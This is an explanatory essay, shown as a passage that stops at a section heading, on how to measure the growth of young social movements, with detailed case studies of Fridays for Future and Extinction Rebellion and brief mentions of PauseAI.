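# How quickly young social movements grow, from Fridays for Future to Extinction Rebellion

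## How to date a movement's start and measure its growth

A social movement is a sustained effort by people who act together, largely outside parties and elections, to bring about or stop a change. Movements grow at very different speeds. Fridays for Future, the school strikes for action on climate change, grew from one Swedish pupil in August 2018 to more than a million people on a single day in March 2019. Many others never draw a large crowd. PauseAI, a protest group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, seems so far to be one of the slower ones. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutchman, founded it in May 2023, and more than three years later its protests still drew hundreds of people, or roughly a thousand at most.

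How quickly a movement appears to have grown depends on the start date, the quantity measured, and the size at which it stops being small. Changing any one of them can make the same growth look slow or fast.

### The starting date

The earliest possible start date for a movement is the founding of a precursor, an earlier group or campaign that supplied the movement's founders, methods, contacts or money. Later options are the founding of the group itself and then its first public action, which is usually a stranger's first chance to join in.

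For PauseAI, the choice of start date hardly matters because the possible dates all fall within about two months of each other, a small gap compared with three and a half years. The group's name echoes a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. PauseAI's *About Us* and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) both say that the group was founded in Utrecht in May 2023 and that its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A PauseAI notice (2023) dates that protest to 23 May. However, a Politico report that a blog reposted as *Rag tag group* (2023) says the group launched a month before the Brussels protest, which would mean April, and a list of protests from PauseAI puts actions in London and San Francisco a few days before the Brussels one.

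In other cases, the gap between possible start dates is several years. In the summer of 2020, millions of Americans joined protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. His death was a trigger event, meaning an outside event that suddenly raises public attention to an issue. The movement became enormous within days of it. Yet Waging Nonviolence's *New data shows No Kings was one of the largest days* (2025) traces the protests back to years of organising by Black Lives Matter and other groups, beginning in July 2013, when a Florida jury acquitted the man who had killed the teenager Trayvon Martin. Measured from that acquittal, the growth took almost seven years. The shorter figure measures how quickly the public can respond to an event, while the longer one includes the time organisers had already put in.

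When comparing groups, the fairest start date is probably each group's own founding, because that is when it could begin to grow. The comparison should also list the years of any precursor, because a group that inherits trained organisers and a mailing list has a head start that its founding date does not show.

### What to measure

Researchers have most often measured protest by counting events. Biggs (2015), in *Size Matters*, reviewed 41 articles that sociology journals had published since 2000 and found that 83% used this measure. Biggs thinks this is a mistake because it gives a vigil of ten people the same weight as a march of a million. In a near-complete record of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., for 1982 and 1991, only 1% had more than 10,000 participants, but those accounted for 69% of all demonstrators. The differences don't even out over a year either. Across the United States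 from 1960 to 1995, the yearly number of demonstrations was only weakly correlated (0.10) with the yearly number of demonstrators.

A count of local groups, a movement's units in single towns or schools, has a related weakness because it measures how widely a movement has spread rather than how many people take part. The Women's March of January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration, took place in about 650 locations. The No Kings protests against Trump on 14 June 2025 took place in more than three times as many, but Waging Nonviolence reports comparable total turnout for the two days.

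Membership is even vaguer, because many young movements keep no membership list and anyone can join an online chat. After an attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, Fortune reported that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server, while the group said he had never been a member. Both can be true, so anyone counting members would have to decide whether to include people who only take part in online chats.

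Arrest counts are useful because police record them, but they depend far more on tactics and policing than on how many people protest. In March 2018, at least 2.6 million people protested in the United States and police arrested 331 of them, according to Good Authority's *These are the four largest protests since Trump was inaugurated* (2018). At least 286 of those arrests came from 12 acts of civil disobedience. For a group like Extinction Rebellion, whose members set out to be arrested, arrest counts give some indication of commitment, but they can't be used to compare the group with one that holds permitted marches.

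The remaining measure is turnout on a coordinated day, meaning the total attendance on one date when a movement holds protests in many places. Adding up a whole year would count the keenest protesters many times, whereas few people can attend marches in two towns on the same afternoon. Measuring turnout also avoids a problem with counting events that Biggs points out. One American catalogue of protests recorded vigils and processions in 21 cities, all for the same cause on the same day, as a single event. The number of people who came is the same whether those are counted as one event or 21.

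### Counting a crowd

Marches are not ticketed, so nearly every turnout figure is an estimate, and many come from people with a stake in the result. *How many were there when it mattered?* (2011) observes that one side inflates the number, the other reduces it, and journalists often report a figure in between.

A sounder method multiplies the area a crowd fills by the density of people in it. The US Park Police once did this for rallies on the National Mall in Washington, using a formula that divides the Mall into eight panels and starts from the square footage of each (Salon, 2003). For a very large crowd, aerial photographs are needed to show how much of the space is full. At a smaller rally in January 2003, two professors, Clark McPhail and John McCarthy, could instead walk through the crowd many times and note its edges.

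Even two attempts to measure the same crowd can differ by a factor of two. The Park Police put the Million Man March of 1995 at 400,000 people, while researchers at Boston University analysed the same crowd and, according to CJR, arrived at a figure closer to 800,000. The march's organiser, Louis Farrakhan, threatened to sue over the Park Police figure, and Congress then barred the agency from publishing estimates.

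Organisers' claims can be further off than that. After March for Our Lives, the students' demonstration against gun violence on 24 March 2018, the organisers announced that more than 850,000 people had marched in Washington. According to Clemens (2018), *How did March for Our Lives crowd size compare to Women's March*, they pointed to reports in major news media when ABC asked for the basis of the figure. Some of those media had cited the organisers. Check Your Fact's *Did March For Our Lives Draw 850,000 People?* (2018) compares the claim with two analyses of images. An analytics firm found about 200,000 people at the peak, and a team under the crowd scientist G. Keith Still found about 180,000. A peak count misses people who left early or came late, but it is unlikely to have missed 650,000. The city's Metro carried about 560,000 riders that day and about a million on the day of the Women's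 March, for which the same two teams had estimated 440,000 and 470,000 marchers. If the organisers' figure were right, March for Our Lives would have been nearly twice as large as the Women's March, with little more than half as many Metro riders. Charter buses may explain some of the gap, though many people had taken them to the Women's March too.

When a coordinated day of protest spans hundreds of towns, nobody can photograph every crowd, so the practical method is to add up local reports. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a joint project of Harvard and the University of Connecticut, does this for the United States. It grew out of a spreadsheet that two political scientists started for the Women's March. They used reports from police, city officials and organisers, and counted heads in photographs and video for some of the smaller marches (Fortune, 2017). In *This is what we learned by counting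 the women's marches*, Pressman and Chenoweth (2017) report at least 653 marches with between 3.3 and 5.2 million participants in total.

Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)*, coders give each gathering in each place on each date its own row in a table, however few people came. They collect every reported size and turn vague words into the smallest number that fits, so "dozens" becomes 24, "hundreds" 200 and "thousands" 2,000. The lowest and highest figures become the low and high estimates. Where no report gives a size, coders estimate it from photographs or video, except for crowds in the thousands or more. Failing that, they use the number of people who marked themselves on the event's Facebook page as having gone. If that is missing too, they leave the size blank. Adding up all the low estimates and all the high ones gives the range for the day. For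 a single figure, the project takes the midpoint. In an example from the Ash Center's *The Real Numbers* (2024), reports of "thousands", "tens of thousands" and "about 30,000" yield a low of 2,000, a high of 30,000 and a point estimate of 16,000.

Such a range shows how far the reports disagree, not a statistical margin of error. If every report of a march repeats the organisers' number, the range will be narrow and wrong. Events with no reported size also lower the total. For No Kings in June 2025, the consortium estimated 2 to 4.8 million people but had no size for 18% of the events, almost all of them in small towns.

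Two further weaknesses affect estimates for young movements. First, the conventions for turning words into numbers vary. The consortium counts "hundreds" as 200, but Biggs mentions a European dataset that uses 300 and a researcher who used 500. Second, the press often doesn't report small protests. In the near-complete Washington record, more than half of all demonstrations had 25 people or fewer, while such events made up only 7% of a national catalogue built from the *New York Times*. Biggs takes some comfort from this because small events add so little to the total, but it makes a movement's early years hard to date, since almost all of its protests are small then. The consortium tries to catch these events by searching social media and activists' own pages, but it covers only the United States, and Fridays for Future, Extinction Rebellion and PauseAI all began in Europe.

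### The size ladder and the breakout

Conflicting counts matter less if one thinks in powers of ten, as Biggs recommends. The two best-known figures for the Million Man March, 400,000 and one million, are 5.6 and 6.0 as base-ten logarithms, and either figure makes it one of the largest demonstrations in American history. A movement's size can be measured this way with thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people on one coordinated day. March for Our Lives passed the highest threshold in Washington alone, according to both the organisers' count and the estimate from satellite images. The thresholds apply to the day's total across all locations, since many of the individual crowds may be small. About 68% of the women's marches in 2017 had 1,000 participants or fewer.

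The ladder is unreliable when a count falls close to a rung. When PauseAI marched in London on 21 November 2026, Mills (2026) put the turnout at around 1,000 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, while Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, reported hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. After three and a half years, the group had just about reached the first rung by Mills's count but not by Anadolu's.

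Reaching a rung also doesn't measure speed, since a movement could take a decade to reach 1,000 people. A breakout is a rise in participation of tenfold or more within twelve months that ends above 1,000 people. A sixteenfold rise from 5 people to 80 doesn't qualify because it ends below 1,000, nor does a rise from 400 to 3,000, which is only 7.5-fold. A breakout can be dated to the first coordinated day that meets both conditions, and the small phase is the time from the movement's start to that day. A movement without a breakout is still in its small phase, however old it is.

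### Doubling time

A finer measure of speed is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant rate. If turnout rises from N1 to N2 over a period t, the doubling time T is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N2/N1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula works out how many doublings lie between the two counts and divides the period by that number. A tenfold rise in twelve months, the minimum for a breakout, corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

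Suppose a movement brings out 100 people one spring and, by the organisers' count, 1,600 the next. That is four doublings in a year, so the doubling time T is three months. If the police counted only 400 people that second spring, there were two doublings and T is six months. A breakout requires more than tenfold growth in a year, so the year qualifies on the organisers' figure but not on the police figure, nor on the midpoint of 1,000, which is exactly tenfold. The projections differ even more. At the organisers' pace, the movement would reach 100,000 people in another year and a half. Starting from the police count and growing at the slower pace, it would need about four years.

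The same fourfold uncertainty matters much less when a movement has grown enormously. If the invented movement had grown from 100 people to 102,400 in the year, it would have doubled ten times. Cutting the final count to a quarter would still leave eight doublings, and T would rise only from 1.2 months to 1.5. Doubling times are therefore fairly reliable for famous movements that grew very fast, but unreliable for small groups, where one generous headcount can create or hide a trend.

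If organisers exaggerate every turnout figure by the same factor, the ratio N2/N1 stays the same, and so does the doubling time. Mixing sources distorts the result, for instance when the figure for the first protest is a reporter's headcount and the figure for the latest comes from a press release. Even with a single source, two dates are a weak basis for estimating a growth rate, because turnout seldom grows smoothly. It jumps after a trigger event and falls in bad weather, so a doubling time calculated from a rainy weekday protest and the largest march of the year mostly reflects the choice of dates.

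## Fridays for Future: from one striker to a million in seven months

On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old Swedish pupil, skipped school and sat alone outside the parliament in Stockholm to protest against inaction on climate change. She came back every school day for three weeks and posted about it on Instagram and Twitter, as the University of Tartu's *Who follows in the steps of Greta Thunberg* (2020) recounts, then struck on Fridays. By 15 March 2019, 207 days after the first sit-in, more than a million people in over a hundred countries were striking.

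### The curve, date by date

The strikes spread first within Sweden. *Protest for a future*, a 2019 study of the strikers by Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues, traces them from Stockholm to neighbouring Nacka and then to Gothenburg, Malmö, Umeå and Örebro. On 2 November, people in 19 places around Sweden joined Thunberg's strike, as did some in other countries. But even in Stockholm, the weekly protests never drew more than a couple of hundred people before March.

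The first large count is for the week of 30 November, when pupils in Australia held a national strike. Fridays for Future's table of its global strikes lists 26,783 people at 160 events in 13 countries that week, with 123 of the events in Sweden and Australia. Since the movement had started with one person, the week qualifies as a breakout, and would even if the true turnout were a tenth of the reported one. The small phase therefore lasted at most 102 days.

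In some countries the strikes then grew abruptly. In Zürich about 500 pupils struck on 14 December, and a week later about 4,000 did so across several Swiss cities, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the second covers more places. Researchers put the crowd in Lausanne alone on 15 March at 12,000 to 15,000. Between the end of November and that day, the number of strikes in the movement's table rose from 5 to 210 in Germany and from 4 to 142 in the United Kingdom.

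Much of this growth became visible only at the last moment. A week before the March strike, organisers had registered 359 events with Fridays for Future, about an eighth of the 2,700 that took place on the day.

Estimates of the March turnout differ, and most come from the organisers. Fortune (2019) reported their figure of 1.4 million, while Fleming (2019), in *From Sweden to India, school climate strikes have gone global*, gave 1.5 million. Wahlström and colleagues use the best-known figure, 1.6 million. According to a campaign statement reproduced on Worldmapper, a site that maps world data, that figure covers the whole week of 15 March rather than the Friday alone. The movement's table now gives 2.6 million for the same week, presumably because local groups kept sending in results.

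The next global strike was on 24 May, a month after Extinction Rebellion's protests in London. Organisers said it was larger than the March strike, according to Fortune, but the movement's table has no column for that week. Numbers then fell during the European school holidays, and in August the environmental news site EcoWatch reported that people were already asking whether the movement had peaked.

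The largest strikes came in the week of 20 to 27 September 2019. The organisers' total was 6.6 million on the last day, according to the Global Climate Strike campaign's website, and later rose to 7.6 million. De Moor, Uba and colleagues use the higher number in *Protest for a future II*, the sequel to the March study. *Is there a Future for the Climate Strike Movement?* (2022), from the Potsdam research institute RIFS, puts turnout at more than six million. Euronews (2023) gives about four million, which is closer to the movement's count for the first of the two Fridays. Even single crowds were hard to count, and the researchers' range for Berlin is 100,000 to 270,000.

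The September total covers two Fridays, so it double-counts anyone who marched on both. Comparing single weeks is fairer. On the movement's own figures, turnout rose by about 70%, from 2.6 million in March to 4.4 million in the week of 20 September. With the usual figures of 1.6 and 7.6 million, turnout appears to have nearly quintupled.

The table below gives the main entries in the movement's count, which a Fridays for Future working group keeps. Each row covers Monday to Sunday. The reporting rate appears to be the share of events for which somebody sent in a turnout figure.

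| Week including | Countries | Events | People | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2018 | 13 | 160 | 27,000 | 11% |
| 15 March 2019 | 152 | 3,265 | 2,606,000 | 38% |
| 20 September 2019 | 182 | 5,800 | 4,444,000 | 60% |
| 27 September 2019 | 182 | 4,110 | 4,330,000 | 49% |
| 29 November 2019 | 163 | 3,822 | 1,192,000 | 22% |
| 24 April 2020 (online) | 98 | 856 | 287,000 | 12% |
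| 25 September 2020 | 110 | 1,482 | 332,000 | 49% |
| 24 September 2021 | 122 | 2,065 | 1,453,000 | 46% |
| 23 September 2022 | 116 | 969 | 707,000 | 51% |
| 3 March 2023 | 78 | 605 | 471,000 | 45% |

### Why "doubling every ten days" misleads

Growth from one person to a million takes just under 20 doublings. Over 207 days, the doubling time is

T = 207 × ln 2 / ln(1,000,000) ≈ 10.4 days

The doubling time T is 10.0 days if 1.6 million people took part in March instead of one million, and 9.7 days if 2.6 million did, so the disagreement about the March count hardly changes T.

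The assumption of a constant rate matters far more. A movement that doubled every 10.4 days from a single person would have had about 140 strikers on 2 November and 900 on 30 November. The real protests stayed small for most of the autumn, then jumped to almost 27,000 strikers by 30 November, about thirty times the predicted number. Growth then slowed. On the movement's own figures, turnout doubled about every 16 days between the end of November and the middle of March, but the doubling time between March and September was about eight months. If the ten-day pace had continued after March, the number of strikers would have exceeded the world's population by the end of July 2019.

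All of these dates are also peaks. Ordinary Fridays were much smaller, so a smooth curve through the global strikes overstates turnout in the weeks between them. Growth is more accurately described as a nearly flat autumn followed by a few large steps, most of them on dates that organisers had announced in advance. Anyone estimating the growth rate in October 2018 would have had little data beyond small weekly protests in Swedish towns.

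### How the strike spread

A school strike is easy to copy. A single pupil can hold one with a cardboard sign, without money or an organisation, and skipping lessons makes even a lone striker interesting to a local newspaper. Striking every Friday also let pupils in different towns protest on the same day without having to agree on a date.

Thunberg's speech at the UN climate summit in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018 circulated widely online and brought her a much larger audience. The Zürich strike of 14 December took place while the summit was still under way. But the summit opened on 2 December, two days after the Australian strike, so it can't have caused the breakout. It more likely helped an idea that was already spreading reach countries where few pupils had heard of it. Press coverage probably did the same. By the spring, the strikes were on prime-time television and Thunberg was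 speaking at high-level political meetings.

Schools made it easier to get people who had heard about a strike to join it, an advantage few other movements have. Pupils see the same few hundred people every day, so they can quickly find out who else is going. In the days before the March strike in Stockholm, some school classes announced that they would meet at a nearby square and walk to the rally together. More classes said they would come too, and the protest, which the organisers had planned as a stationary rally, began with a march. The organisers had hoped for more than 1,000 people but expected fewer, and 3,000 to 5,000 came. De Moor and colleagues cite research finding that young participants tend to make protests larger, partly because whole schools can join at once.

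### What the surveys of strikers found

The best evidence on recruitment comes from the two survey studies. On 15 March 2019, Wahlström and colleagues surveyed crowds in 13 cities in Sweden, the United Kingdom, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland, Austria, Switzerland and Italy. The crowds ranged from about 300 people in Truro, in south-west England, to up to 35,000 in Brussels.

Interviewers tend to pick people who look approachable, so in these surveys a second researcher chose the participants by counting rows in a moving march or steps inwards from the edge of a standing crowd. Those chosen received a flyer with a link to an online questionnaire, and every fifth person also answered a few questions on the spot. The teams approached more than 10,000 people and received 1,905 responses. In September, De Moor and colleagues used the same method in 19 cities in 16 countries, this time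 including Sydney, New York and Mexico City. They approached over 13,000 people and received 3,154 responses.

The surveys probably make the crowds look older than they were. Fewer than one in five of the people approached in March filled in the questionnaire, and those who didn't might have answered differently. In Stockholm, 76% of the people interviewed on the spot were under 20, compared with 54% of those who answered online. The researchers also left out most younger children for ethical reasons.

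In March, 32.9% of school students said someone had personally asked them to come. Of these, 70.5% named a friend, about half a schoolmate, 16.8% a teacher and 14.5% a parent. Far more students (72.4%) had asked someone else to come, and fewer than 3% came alone. Among all respondents who had recruited others, 67.9% had come without a personal invitation, so most recruiters were starting a chain of invitations.

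When asked how they had mainly learned about the demonstration, 54.7% of students named people they knew and 34.4% social media, while fewer than 11% named newspapers, radio, television or advertisements. The press may still have mattered, since students could have heard of Thunberg on television long before a friend mentioned a particular strike. About 45% of students said that she had affected their decision to join "quite" or "very much". Her influence was weaker in Brussels, where the group Youth for Climate had well-known leaders of its own.

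On average, 38% of the school students at the March strikes had never demonstrated before, ranging from 22.6% in Brussels to 50.6% in Bremen. Earlier research had found an average of 10% across demonstrations, though those crowds were older and had had more years to attend one. The University of Tartu's article reports that in September, a third of young participants and 9% of those over 20 had never taken part in any political action. That question covers more than demonstrations, so the March and September figures don't show a trend.

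The median age of the crowds rose from 21 in March to 28 in September, and the share aged 14 to 19 fell from 45% to 31%. Some of this change came from surveying different cities, but the teenage share also fell in six of the seven countries surveyed both times, with Italy the exception. The movement had asked adults to join the September strikes, and many did. The share of all respondents whose main source of information was social media rose from 33% to 41%. The school networks that had brought the movement its first million strikers were probably no longer enough to keep it growing.

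Both surveys covered only people who turned up, so they can't show how many pupils refused an invitation, or how many invited their whole class and ended up protesting alone.

### The climate protests that came before

Global days of climate action existed before the school strikes. De Moor and colleagues trace them to protests around UN climate summits since the 2000s. Wahlström and colleagues list waves of climate protest in Sweden going back to 2006. Swedes made up 21% of respondents in a survey of the large protests at the 2009 Copenhagen summit. The People's Climate March of September 2014 drew about 400,000 people in New York by the organisers' count, and supporters marched in many other countries.

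The closest forerunner was a student climate strike on 30 November 2015, the opening day of the UN summit in Paris. Its organisers reported more than 50,000 participants in over 100 countries, about twice the number in Fridays for Future's table for the week of the Australian strike, exactly three years later. The 2015 strike did not become a mass movement, even though it used the same tactic, appealed to the same age group and coincided with a more prominent summit. Those factors alone therefore can't have been enough to produce the growth of 2019. Zero Hour, an American youth climate group that marched in Washington a month before Thunberg's first strike, did not grow that way either.

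Several things were different in 2018. Thunberg repeated the strike every week, which gave latecomers another chance to join, and journalists had a single person to write about. Sweden had just had a summer of record heat and forest fires, and in October the UN's climate panel published a widely reported study on the dangers of warming beyond 1.5 degrees. Any of these could explain the different outcome, but two cases are too few to tell which does.

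The earlier protests also make the starting date less clear. Counted from the 2015 strike, the movement took three years to break out, rather than at most 102 days. Thunberg's first sit-in still seems the better start, because no organisation appears to have continued from one strike to the other, and she has credited the idea to pupils in Parkland, Florida, who refused to go to school after a shooting there. Some adult strikers did come from the older climate movement. In March 2019, 35% of adult strikers belonged to or financially supported environmental organisations, compared with 9.8% of school students.

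### Turnout after 2019

The decline began before the pandemic. In the week of 29 November 2019, the movement counted 1.2 million people, about a quarter of its September peak. Missing data probably explains some of the fall, since the reporting rate dropped from 60% to 22%, but the number of events also fell by a third. According to RIFS, the movement had trouble reaching beyond the urban middle class, and trade unions were more hesitant to back it than green parties and environmental groups were. RIFS says the pandemic then halted the first cycle of strikes.

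On 24 April 2020 the movement held its global strike online. In Germany almost 62,000 people had added themselves to a map of the country by that evening, according to LSE's *Online strikes with the usual suspects* (2020). The worldwide online total was 287,000, but it isn't comparable with the other figures in the series because signing up on a website takes much less effort than marching.

The street protests then partly recovered. In September 2021, two days before a German general election, the movement counted 1.45 million people, a third of the number in its best week of 2019. It counted about half as many a year later, and 471,000 in March 2023, the last entry in the table.

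Figures for more recent years cover only single cities, and some are for climate marches in general. We Don't Have Time's *The Loud Majority* (2026), a campaign to revive large climate demonstrations, puts a 2025 march in The Hague at more than 45,000 people. For 2026 it lists six marches of at least 10,000, including one of more than 50,000 in Stockholm on 23 August and one of 24,000 in Berlin on 18 April. These are mostly organisers' figures, and police gave a lower one for Berlin.

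The strikes that Fridays for Future itself called in autumn 2026 were smaller. On 16 October, after a summer of record heat, the movement counted about 10,000 people in Vienna (News.at, *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze*, 2026), where researchers had estimated 30,000 in September 2019. The German branch called its strike for 13 November, during the UN climate summit in Antalya (Fridays for Future, *Auf die Straße am 13.11.!*, 2026). Böhm's *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (2026) reports 3,000 people in Hamburg and lower turnout than in the past in both Hamburg and Bremen. Rhein-Zeitung's *Hunderte Teilnehmende bei «Klimastreiks» in Rheinland-Pfalz* (2026) put the number of strikers in the hundreds across Rhineland-Palatinate, a state of about four million people.

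## Extinction Rebellion: two years of little notice, then a rapid rise

Extinction Rebellion is a British movement whose members block roads and invite arrest to demand faster action on climate change. Its founders began organising together in 2016 under another name, Rising Up!, but few people noticed their campaigns. Extinction Rebellion held its first large protest on 31 October 2018, while the Swedish school strikes were still small, and most people who heard about the group thought it was new.

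### Rising Up!, 2016 to 2018

Rising Up! developed through six weekend gatherings, mostly in activists' homes, over the two years from early 2016. About twenty people came to each, according to The Ecologist's *Lessons from Extinction Rebellion*, but only about ten came regularly. The most regular attendees were Roger Hallam, an organic farmer who later researched protest at King's College London; Gail Bradbrook, who had trained in biophysics; and her partner, Simon Bramwell.

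One of the network's first protests was also the largest for which a size was reported. On 19 November 2016, after the government had backed a third runway at Heathrow airport, about 250 people demonstrated there and police arrested 15 of them (Energy Live News, *Heathrow protest leads to 15 arrests*, 2016). A small group lay down in front of traffic on a motorway spur while others chanted from a flyover (HuffPost, *15 Held After Airport Expansion Protesters Lie Down In Road Near Heathrow*).

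Later actions were much smaller. Early in 2017 the group used cars to block the road tunnel into the airport. Three protesters had locked themselves to one of the vehicles, police told HuffPost (*Heathrow Protest Over Third Runway Blocks Tunnel On M4*). Hallam also helped organise Stop Killing Londoners, a campaign against air pollution. On 30 October 2017 seven of its members blocked Tower Bridge, and police arrested all seven. One of them, Stu Basden, who later co-founded Extinction Rebellion, told the East London Advertiser that eight earlier roadblocks had brought no adequate response.

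Most of these campaigns failed to win support or media attention, according to *Extinction Rebellion*, Carvalho and Gardner's chapter in a handbook on climate action. Their size is probably one reason, since a protest by seven people on a bridge is reported only as local traffic news. Another may be that sympathetic strangers could hardly join such actions. *A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020) describes the older style of environmental direct action as relying on surprise and on small groups whose members trusted each other.

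The founders had some success on a smaller scale. Real Media, an activist news site, reports that Hallam's campaign at King's College, which included hunger strikes and arrests, took six weeks to win a promise from the college to sell its fossil fuel investments. Hallam later called the early Rising Up! campaigns rubbish, but he thought the group had needed to learn from failure.

### What the founders changed in 2018

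In December 2017 Hallam wrote a short strategy paper arguing that the group should turn to climate change as a whole and present it as a threat to everyone's survival. Campaigners generally believed that frightening people made them lose interest. Hallam agreed that this was true of most people but thought 1% to 5% would be frightened enough to act. When the group discussed the plan in January 2018, Bradbrook and Basden wanted more time to prepare. In April, at a meeting of about 15 people in Stroud, a town in the west of England, the group decided to go ahead. Extinction Rebellion was at first only the name of Rising Up!'s next campaign.

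Much of Extinction Rebellion's design came from Momentum, an approach to organising that two American activists, Carlos Saavedra and Paul Engler, helped to develop (unrelated to the Labour Party group of the same name). Momentum tries to combine the slow building of a lasting membership, as in trade unions, with mass protest, which can draw huge crowds within days but often loses them again. A small core first writes down the movement's story, strategy and structure, so that strangers can later start their own groups without waiting for instructions. The movement then stages a dramatic action, uses meetings and training to bring in the people it attracted, and gives them a date for the next action.

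Bradbrook had attended one of Saavedra's training courses in 2017, and the founders had spent much of the Rising Up! period writing a strategy. They cut the draft from 50 pages to seven and kept revising it. The finished campaign had three demands: the government should tell the truth about the climate, cut net emissions to zero by 2025, and set up a citizens' assembly of randomly chosen members of the public to decide how. Anyone who accepted the demands and ten principles could start a local group.

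One principle set the goal of mobilising 3.5% of the population, a threshold the founders took from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on civil resistance. That would be about 2.3 million people in the United Kingdom, far more than Extinction Rebellion has ever brought out. Critics quoted by Carvalho and Gardner object that the research mostly concerned undemocratic countries. The founders' methods may have recruited people well even if their theory of how protest changes policy was wrong.

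The main recruiting tool was a 50-minute public talk. Hallam and a younger organiser, Robin Boardman, took it around England and Wales, according to a later instalment of The Ecologist's *Lessons from Extinction Rebellion* by Douglas Rogers, who joined the movement in November 2018. The speakers explained the climate science, paused for two minutes so that listeners could take in how they felt, and argued for civil disobedience. They aimed first at people disgruntled with Greenpeace, the Green Party and similar groups. They also trained new recruits to give the talk, so the number of speakers could grow along with the audience.

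After the first few talks, Hallam and Boardman estimated that half of their listeners would help organise, 30% would risk arrest and 10% would go to prison. At those rates, they would need about 3,300 listeners to find 1,000 people willing to be arrested. However, the figures come from the organisers, and people may not keep promises made in a meeting. Carvalho and Gardner, citing a history of the movement by Steve Melia, report that the early talks attracted a few anarchists, vegans and anti-capitalists, but not many local people from outside activism. The two accounts are compatible, because half of a small audience of activists is still a small number of people.

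The founders had invited arrest before, as at Tower Bridge. In 2018 they planned to do it on a scale that would fill police cells and force the government to either tolerate the blockades or arrest thousands of people. They needed people who had never broken the law, so they ran training sessions in non-violent protest around the country. They also announced the main protests in advance, and people who didn't want to be arrested could stand in the crowd.

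### From Parliament Square to Oxford Circus

The campaign's first public action, on 31 August 2018, was a tiny roadblock in Trafalgar Square. In October about 25 people occupied Greenpeace's London offices to ask for its support and invite its members to the launch. On 31 October, Extinction Rebellion read out a "Declaration of Rebellion" in Parliament Square. About 500 people had signed up on Facebook, and organisers usually expect half of such sign-ups to turn up, but estimates of the crowd run from 1,000 to 1,500.

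Much larger protests followed within weeks. On 17 November people blocked five bridges across the Thames. The Ecologist's *How Extinction Rebellion 'reaped a whirlwind'* reports that groups arriving by coach from other parts of England and Wales were supposed to block four of them, and that on Waterloo Bridge a crowd of newcomers walked into the road before the assigned team from Manchester did. The table compares Rising Up!'s protests with these.

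| Date | Protest | People | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2016 | Heathrow | about 250 | 15 |
| 30 October 2017 | Tower Bridge | 7 | 7 |
| 31 October 2018 | Declaration of Rebellion | 1,000 to 1,500 | 15 |
| 17 November 2018 | Five London bridges | thousands | more than 100 in the week |
| 15 April 2019 onwards | Eleven days in central London | thousands | 1,148 |

The arrest total for the November week comes from Resilience's *Extinction Rebellion* (2018), and Real Media puts the total for all of autumn 2018 at about 150. The April figure is from the Metropolitan Police, who arrested 1,076 different people, some of them more than once. Arrests rose more than sevenfold between the autumn and the spring. Turnout may have risen much less or much more than arrests, since reports of both protests give it only as "thousands". Police arrested 15 people at Heathrow and 15 at the Declaration,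 though the crowd at the Declaration was at least four times as large.

In April the protesters occupied Oxford Circus, Marble Arch, Waterloo Bridge and Parliament Square, and groups in at least 34 countries also protested. A second round began in London on 7 October 2019. Carvalho and Gardner say it drew even larger numbers, although police banned the London protests after a week. The Rapid Transition Alliance, a network that promotes rapid action on climate change, says in one place that over 60 countries took part in October and in another that about 35 did. The larger number is probably a mistake, since Carvalho and Gardner report protests in more than 60 cities.

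### Two lengths for the small phase

The Declaration of Rebellion narrowly meets the definition of a breakout. The biggest reported action in the preceding months had about 25 people, so even a crowd of 1,000 was a fortyfold rise. The rise must also end above 1,000, which is uncertain because some accounts say "more than" a thousand people attended and others say "around" a thousand. If the crowd fell short, the bridge blockades met this condition 17 days later, so the choice between the two events hardly affects the result.

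The starting date matters far more.

| Starting date | Small phase, to 31 October 2018 |
|---|---|
| First gatherings, early 2016 | about 33 months |
| Heathrow protest, 19 November 2016 | just over 23 months |
| Decision to launch, April 2018 | 6 to 7 months |
| First action under the new name, 31 August 2018 | 2 months |

The small phase lasted 33 months counted from early 2016, about five times as long as it did counted from April 2018. The shorter figure follows the rule of dating a group from its own founding. But Rising Up! was more than a precursor, because the same few people ran both groups and most of what they offered the public in 2018 had been written before April. The longer figure is therefore a better guide to how long organisers may work before anything grows. When seven people were led off Tower Bridge in October 2017, there was little reason to expect a thousand in Parliament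 Square a year and a day later.

### How local groups spread

Local groups give a more continuous record than the protests do. Gardner, Carvalho and Valenstain (2022), in *Spreading rebellion?*, copied the list of groups from the movement's website in June 2021 and dated each group by its Facebook page's creation date. They give the total as 1,165 in some places and 1,265 in others, but their continental figures add up to 1,265. The groups were in 79 countries, with a third of the groups in the United Kingdom. The table omits groups without a usable date, and the doubling times are calculated from the running total.

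| Period | New groups | Running total | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2019 | 277 | 277 | |
| February to June 2019 | 369 | 646 | 4 months |
| July to September 2019 | 203 | 849 | 8 months |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 180 | 1,029 | 25 months |
| May 2020 to June 2021 | 46 | 1,075 | over 15 years |

People created 10 groups in October 2018 and 131 in November. A second peak came in May 2019, the month after the April protests. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the November bridge protest and the April protests spread the movement. Carvalho and Gardner add that many activists they later interviewed named the protests as their reason for joining or starting a group. After the bridge protest, people went home from London and held meetings, although the founders had expected a quiet December. The organisers could already tell them that the next big protest would begin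 on 15 April.

The link between protests and new groups weakened after that. Only a small peak in new groups followed the October 2019 protests. In January 2020, people in at least 27 countries protested over the Australian bushfires, but no peak followed. Perhaps most of the towns likely to have a group already had one. The groups' start dates are approximate, since an existing group might have set up its Facebook page only when a big protest was near. The researchers recorded when groups began but not when they folded, so the running total could never fall.

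### Help from outside

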